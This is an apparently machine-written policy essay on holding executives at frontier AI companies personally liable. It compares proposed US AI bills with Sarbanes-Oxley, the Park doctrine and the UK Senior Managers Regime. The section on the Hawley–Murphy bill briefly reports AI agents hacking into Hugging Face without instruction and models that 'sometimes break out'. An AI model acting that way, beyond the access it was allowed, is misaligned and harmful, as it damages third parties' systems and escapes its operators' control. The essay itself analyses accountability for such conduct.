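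At Nutrafol, he says, personal liability made him worry about hazards that weren't on the checklist and made sure that bad news reached him early. This is one businessman's recollection, but there is better evidence that personal liability changes how people run companies. In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new marital property laws reduced what newly married bankers could lose if their banks failed. Banks whose managers married after the change borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. These banks were very different from AI companies, but the comparison between bankers is unusually clean because when a banker married probably had little to do with the state of his bank.

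Executives who commit fraud are already liable for it, so Tsetis goes too far when he writes that nothing yet holds the people at the top personally accountable. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can also sue directors and officers who in bad faith ignore a central risk to the business. In 2019 the state's supreme court let such a case proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak that killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. But bad faith is hard to prove, and any damages normally go to the company rather than to the people it hurt.

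### The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by AI agents

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the start of October 2026. In the headline of his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, Murphy promised to make developers "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time".

The senators were responding to a weakness in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not use the current statute to bring a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, replied that only the first company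 this happened to could claim ignorance, since everyone now knows what the models can do.

Kajunju's argument seems better suited to proving recklessness than knowledge, because a company may know that its models sometimes break out without knowing that one is breaking into a particular computer. The hacking law has a recklessness provision, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that a prosecutor could use it against a company that ran a highly capable model with its safeguards deliberately disabled. But that provision applies only if the defendant intentionally accessed the computer, and no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

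The bill would amend the hacking law to fill this gap, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Operators and developers of AI agents would face criminal and civil liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

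"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is unusual in a serious criminal statute. It is also a lower standard than the "reckless design" that Hawley had described a few days earlier, according to Roll Call. Frontier developers routinely test their models' hacking abilities, so they could hardly deny knowing about them, and most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

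It is less clear that the bill would reach executives. Murphy says they could go to prison, but the reported terms apply to operators and developers, and the developer of a frontier model is normally a company. Prosecutors could charge an executive with conspiring in the company's crime or aiding it, but both charges usually require intent. A head of research whose carelessness made the company guilty might therefore avoid conviction. The senators could resolve this by extending liability to any officer who had the authority to put the safeguards in place but did not.

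Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, instead encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm without anyone having to prove fault. Testifying to Hawley's subcommittee on September 30, he said that criminal law had a place, but that hacking statutes require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. Strict liability would be simpler for victims, but it would let the company determine who inside it should answer for the decision that led to the harm.

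### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a much broader bill on September 23. It would ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department*). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

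This bill clearly applies to individuals. Sanders and Casar write in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" such a system. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty" and people up to 20 years in prison, according to a statement from Sanders's office that Stoll quotes in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*. The office compared these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

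Neither the ban as summarized nor the quoted penalty mentions knowledge or intent. Courts usually assume Congress meant to require some guilty knowledge for a crime this serious. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), for example, the Supreme Court held that a man could not be guilty of possessing an unregistered machine gun unless he knew his rifle could fire automatically. By the same reasoning, prosecutors would probably have to show that an executive knew her system had the abilities that made it illegal.

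That could be difficult, because the definition includes any system that "can easily be modified" to match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and nobody can be sure what a model could do after untested modifications. The penalty would also apply to junior engineers as well as chief executives, and only for building a forbidden system, so it would not cover neglecting the safety of a permitted one. An executive who skipped the weapons test on an ordinary frontier model could be punished only if the new department's rules required the test and Congress attached a penalty to breaking them.

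### Older laws on executives

Accounting, food and banking laws have exposed executives to personal penalties for years, with very different requirements of fault.

| Law | Who is exposed | Fault required | Maximum personal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 906 | Chief executive and finance chief who sign | Knew that the report was false | 10 years and $1 million; 20 years and $5 million if willful |
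| US food and drug law, first offense | Anyone with the authority to prevent or correct the violation | None | One year in prison and a fine |
| UK duty of responsibility | Senior manager in charge of the activity | Failed to take reasonable steps | Unlimited fine; a ban from the industry |
| UK offense of causing a bank to fail | Senior managers of banks | Knew of the risk and acted far below a reasonable standard | Seven years in prison and an unlimited fine |

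### Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certification with every annual and quarterly report. It states that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have recently evaluated them. They must confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness in those controls and any fraud by people involved in them.

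Section 906 requires a second, shorter certification that the report meets the legal requirements and is fair in all material respects. The prison terms in the table apply to this second certification. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces section 302 through civil cases.

Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the new provisions. HealthSouth, a hospital company, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy's lawyers argued that these men had committed the fraud and deceived him, and in June 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him of all 36 charges. Four years later, a judge in a civil case found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay $2.88 billion.

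The two cases differed in several ways, including the judge and the audience, but the burden of proof was an important difference. The prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt what Scrushy knew, largely through witnesses who hoped for lighter sentences. Prosecutors have seldom relied on section 906 since. Executives have had more reason to fear civil enforcement. Section 304 lets the SEC recover a year's bonuses and share profits from a chief executive or finance chief when misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that this applies even when the misconduct was someone else's.

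Researchers disagree about how much the certifications achieved. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that investors barely reacted when the SEC made the heads of large companies swear to the accuracy of their accounts in 2002. Hirtle (2006) found that the share prices of bank holding companies that certified rose slightly, perhaps because outsiders find a bank's accounts particularly hard to judge. If that is the reason, certification might be more useful at a frontier AI developer, which is even harder for outsiders to assess.

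Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but more often reached their profit targets by changing the business, for example by cutting research or advertising. Nobody can say how much of either change came from requiring executives to sign financial reports, because the act covered nearly every listed company at once and arrived along with other reforms. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) make the same point about the act as a whole in *SOX after Ten Years*.

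The procedure would transfer to frontier AI fairly easily. Each quarter, the chief executive and the designated executive could certify that they had reviewed the test records, that every promised test had taken place except those they listed, and that they had told the board and the auditor about every serious weakness. Finance chiefs first ask the managers below them to sign similar statements. If AI developers did the same, the head of biological testing would have to report a late weapons test in writing, and the product team could not easily assume that the test was finished.

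The phrase "fairly presents" would not transfer to AI risk certifications, because its meaning rests on decades of accounting rules, professional training and court decisions. An officer who certified that a model's catastrophic risk was acceptably low would have nothing comparable to rely on. METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic's acceleration suggests that two honest officers could sign opposite statements even about a numerical threshold.

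Certifying compliance with the company's own framework avoids this problem, but AI companies could respond by making vaguer promises instead of breaking them. An officer worried about personal liability would have a reason to insist on vague wording. Companies made a similar shift under Sarbanes-Oxley, from manipulating estimates to cutting research. Certification would work better alongside minimum requirements for the framework, such as those the Commerce Department would write under the FRONTIER Act. Until such requirements exist, officers should swear only to facts, which is also the best answer to the dispute over perjury in SB 1047.

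### The Park doctrine

Tsetis's own industry, supplements, has a stricter rule than the one he proposes. Under federal food and drug law, a supplement executive can be guilty of a misdemeanor without knowing about or intending the violation.

The leading case involved John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and wrote to Park about both. When they returned to Baltimore in March 1972, conditions had improved, but there were still signs of rodents. Park testified that he had passed the matter to subordinates he trusted and could not have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

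In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction 6–3. The government had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. An executive could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation.

The DeCoster case showed that the doctrine could lead to prison. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa producer that his son Peter helped run. In 2010 its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that may have made 56,000 people ill. The government accepted that neither man had known the eggs were contaminated. But tests had repeatedly found salmonella in the company's barns, and Jack DeCoster had dealt with the same problem on his Maine farms using precautions that the Iowa company did not adopt in time. Both men pleaded guilty, and in 2015 a judge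 sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

A divided federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. One of the two judges in the majority did so because he considered the DeCosters negligent, and the dissenting judge objected to imprisoning anyone without proof of a guilty mind. The case is therefore weaker authority for jailing a blameless executive than the result may suggest.

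The Park doctrine is attractive for frontier AI because ignorance does not protect executives, which gives them a reason to ask about problems such as a late test. Under a rule that requires knowledge, like section 906 or most of Tsetis's list, an executive is safer if nobody tells her. Park also fits Tsetis's description of how liability changed his own behavior better than his proposal does.

The defense of powerlessness would also help place blame on the people responsible. If the responsible executive tried to delay the launch but had no power to insist, she could say so, and a prosecutor would turn to the head of product who overruled her or the chief executive who set up her role that way. A company that gave its safety executive a title but no authority would therefore expose its other leaders to prosecution. An auditor's report on her "empowerment" would then be evidence of who was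 responsible.

But everyone agrees that a food warehouse should not have rats in it, and the ways to keep them out are well known. Skipping a test or leaving a copy of the model weights unguarded is a similar failure. If a model causes a disaster through an ability that no existing test could detect, however, convicting an executive would amount to punishing bad luck. The doctrine is also tolerable partly because the penalties are small. If legislators borrow it for AI, they should limit it to specific, checkable duties and keep the penalties closer to those the DeCosters received than to Sanders's 20 years.

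### The UK Senior Managers Regime

Britain's regime grew out of the 2008 banking crisis. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that senior bankers had benefited from an "accountability firewall" between themselves and misconduct lower down. Before the regime existed, regulators had fined only one executive, the head of corporate lending, over the collapse of the bank HBOS. They had penalized neither of the chief executives who led the bank before it collapsed.

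Since March 2016, each senior manager at a bank has needed the regulators' approval and a written statement of responsibilities. The bank must also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, so that regulators can look for gaps before anything goes wrong. Insurers joined the regime in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019.

If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalize the manager in charge of the activity involved if she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they took reasonable steps, but it dropped this requirement before the regime began, so regulators have to prove that a manager did not. What counts as reasonable depends on what the manager knew or should have known, how she delegated work, and whether she checked that it was done properly.

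The regulators have penalized few people. By 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had opened 34 investigations into senior managers, and only one had ended in a penalty, according to figures it released under freedom of information law. In that case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban and a further £1.1 million fine for his part in misleading the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Both cases concerned his own conduct, not his supervision of a business.

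The most useful comparison for AI is the case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB when it moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018. The move failed and locked many customers out of their accounts. A sister company had built the system, with help from dozens of subcontractors. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' safety, fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise that company, including by relying on its assurances that it was ready.

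An AI company's designated executive could be in a similar position. If an outside firm tells her that its storage system is ready and she approves the start of training without seeing the access logs, a regulator could reasonably ask why. Abarca's case also shows that regulators can apply the "reasonable steps" standard to a complicated technical project, although there they could judge him against written rules on outsourcing.

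Official evaluations have been favorable but rely heavily on firms' own opinions. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behavior, though firms have an obvious incentive to tell their regulator this. An earlier FCA review was less favorable, finding that firms often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

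In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden over time. Fewer managers would need advance approval, statements of responsibilities would need fewer updates, and junior staff would face less annual checking. The proposals would keep individual accountability, which most of the industry had not asked to abandon.

The statement of responsibilities is probably the easiest part to copy. It would specify who is in charge, which SB 53 leaves open, and would take little effort. The approval of individuals and the reasonable steps duty are harder to transfer because British regulators supervise banks continuously and have published extensive guidance on what they expect. No American office supervises AI developers this way. California's embedded evaluators could provide some of the daily contact, and their reports might gradually establish what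 a careful executive does.

### Scapegoats

The most common objection to personal liability is that companies will choose a scapegoat. The record gives this some support. Regulators fined only Abarca over the TSB failure, although the board and the chief executive had also approved the IT migration. At HealthSouth, prosecutors convicted the finance chiefs but failed to convict the chief executive they worked for.

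An AI company could prepare for personal liability by appointing a responsible executive with no power over launches and letting her take the blame. But regulators can also single out one person when nobody has written down who is responsible for what, as in the HBOS case. It would be better to make responsibility follow authority, as under Park, so that whoever overrules the designated executive takes on her liability for that decision. A company could record this with one signature on the launch approval.

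### Defensive paperwork

An executive who may have to prove that she took reasonable steps will want a record of every step. British firms complained about this record-keeping, and the Treasury's plan to halve the burden suggests that ministers agreed. At a frontier developer, the paperwork would take time from the few specialists who run the tests.

Some of the added paperwork would be useful. An auditor needs a dated record to establish when an executive heard about a problem such as a late weapons test, and informal companies often don't keep one. The greater danger is that staff will write less, because a written warning to an executive is also evidence that she knew. This danger is worst under rules that punish executives only for what they knew. A duty to take reasonable steps reduces it, since an executive who discouraged written warnings would find it hard to argue that she had met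 that duty.

### Recruitment

Qualified people might refuse a job that puts their savings or freedom at risk. *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2009) found that insurance premiums for directors and officers doubled after 2002. Companies still filled their boards, but directors' pay rose considerably, especially at smaller companies, and boards relied more on retired executives and less on serving ones.

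Frontier developers can afford higher salaries, but they can't quickly produce more people who understand both biological weapons tests and corporate politics. The threat of prison for honest misjudgments would probably drive away the most thoughtful candidates first. A narrower rule might usefully lead candidates to refuse the post unless they can stop a release, which is the authority that auditors in Illinois will look for.

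### Insurance and indemnity

If the company or its insurer pays an executive's fine, personal liability becomes corporate liability in practice. Delaware law lets a company cover an officer's costs, and in many cases her fines, if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company's interests. Insurance for executives typically pays for lawyers and settlements but excludes deliberate crimes.

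Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees, and forbids anyone to insure against those fines, though insurance can still cover the cost of a defense. American courts have likewise refused to let companies reimburse executives for bonuses recovered under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An AI law could copy both rules in a sentence or two.

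Even an uninsured fine may mean little to a founder worth billions. Abarca's £81,620 fine would not have changed a launch decision at any frontier developer. A ban from senior posts in the industry would matter more, as would losing a year's share profits whenever the company had to correct a false statement about its safety tests. Neither penalty requires a prosecutor to prove the founder's state of mind.
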